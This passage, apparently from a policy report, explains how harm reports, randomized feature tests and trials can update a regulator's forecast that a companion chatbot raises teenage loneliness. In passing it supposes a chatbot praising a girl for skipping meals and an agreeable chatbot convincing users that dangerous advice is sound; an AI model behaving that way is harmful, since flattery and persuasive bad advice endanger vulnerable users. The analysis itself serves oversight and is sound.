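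Reports are especially useful for products that behave differently with each user. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* points out that laboratory tests and population surveys tend to miss harms to small groups of users. It describes a public list of possible harms that would be serious if real. Researchers would move each entry up, down or off the list as evidence came in. The list would help researchers choose what to study and give companies early notice of problems they might fix, but it would not confirm any harm.

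Bastian (2015), in *Five key things to know about data on adverse effects*, distinguishes an adverse event, which happens to someone receiving a treatment, from an adverse effect, which the treatment causes. A report can show at most that the event happened. Reporting systems also miss many side effects, 94% of them by an estimate Stegenga cites. At that rate, 60 reports would represent 1,000 cases, but the share reported could be quite different for a chatbot, and it would change whenever a case made the news.

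People mostly report what is sudden and obvious. If a drug adds two pounds to a patient's weight, the effect may go unnoticed, even if it happens to millions of people. A 3-point rise in loneliness may go unnoticed too, since no teenager could tell that the chatbot had caused it. An official who received no complaints about loneliness would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the forecast was right. Complaints that the chatbot had praised a girl for skipping meals would be much more informative, especially if they included the conversation.

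Companies may hold more reports of harm than regulators do. For the flu drug oseltamivir, the manufacturer's system contained 2,466 psychiatric and neurological events, while the US regulator's system contained 1,805 events of all kinds.

Reports are far more useful when the company has assigned features at random. Suppose equal numbers of users have a more agreeable and a less agreeable version of a chatbot, and the company receives 30 reports of dangerous advice from the first group and 12 from the second. Most cases probably go unreported, but if the same share is reported in both groups, the agreeable version causes about two and a half times as many. The comparison fails if agreeableness also affects whether users report bad advice. Users may never report dangerous advice if the chatbot has convinced them that it is sound.

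### How a result should change the forecast

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes updating forecasts with field tests and usage data among its research priorities for AI safety. For the companion chatbot, a simplified calculation shows roughly how far the official should revise the forecast.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the chatbot raises loneliness by 3 points and a 70% chance that it has no effect. A trial with 80% power would find a significant rise 80% of the time if the forecast is true, and 2.5% of the time if the chatbot has no effect. The probability of the forecast after the trial would be:

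| Result | Power of the trial | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Users significantly lonelier | 80% | 93% |
| No significant rise | 80% | 8% |
| No significant rise | 37% | 22% |
| No significant rise | 7% | 29% |

A forecast of 93% would pass every threshold for action in the earlier illustration, including the 83% at which a ban becomes better than a partly effective safeguard. If the forecast were 8%, it would be below the 10% needed to justify even a fully effective safeguard, and the official could let the company bring back the daily messages. But a null result from a trial as weak as the weakest that Tsang and colleagues examined would lower the forecast by only one percentage point, so the company could not reasonably cite it as proof of safety.

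The 93% is too high in practice. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the chatbot might raise loneliness by only 1 point, and a trial can find a significant rise in that case too. Teenagers would also know whether they had the chatbot or were still waiting for it, which could affect their answers. A positive result is therefore better evidence for some rise in loneliness than for a rise of at least 3 points.

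The experiment on features would test the mechanism. Suppose that users without the daily messages spend 40 minutes a day on the chatbot instead of 60. If they also see more of their friends and are less lonely, the official should become more confident in displacement. If they are less lonely but see their friends no more often, the messages do harm by some other route, perhaps by keeping teenagers up late. If neither changes, the result is only weak evidence against displacement, because 20 minutes a day may be too little to matter.

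The official should set a review date when adopting the safeguard. By the time the trial's results arrive, the company may have replaced the model behind the chatbot, so the official will have to check whether the new version still has the features the trial tested.
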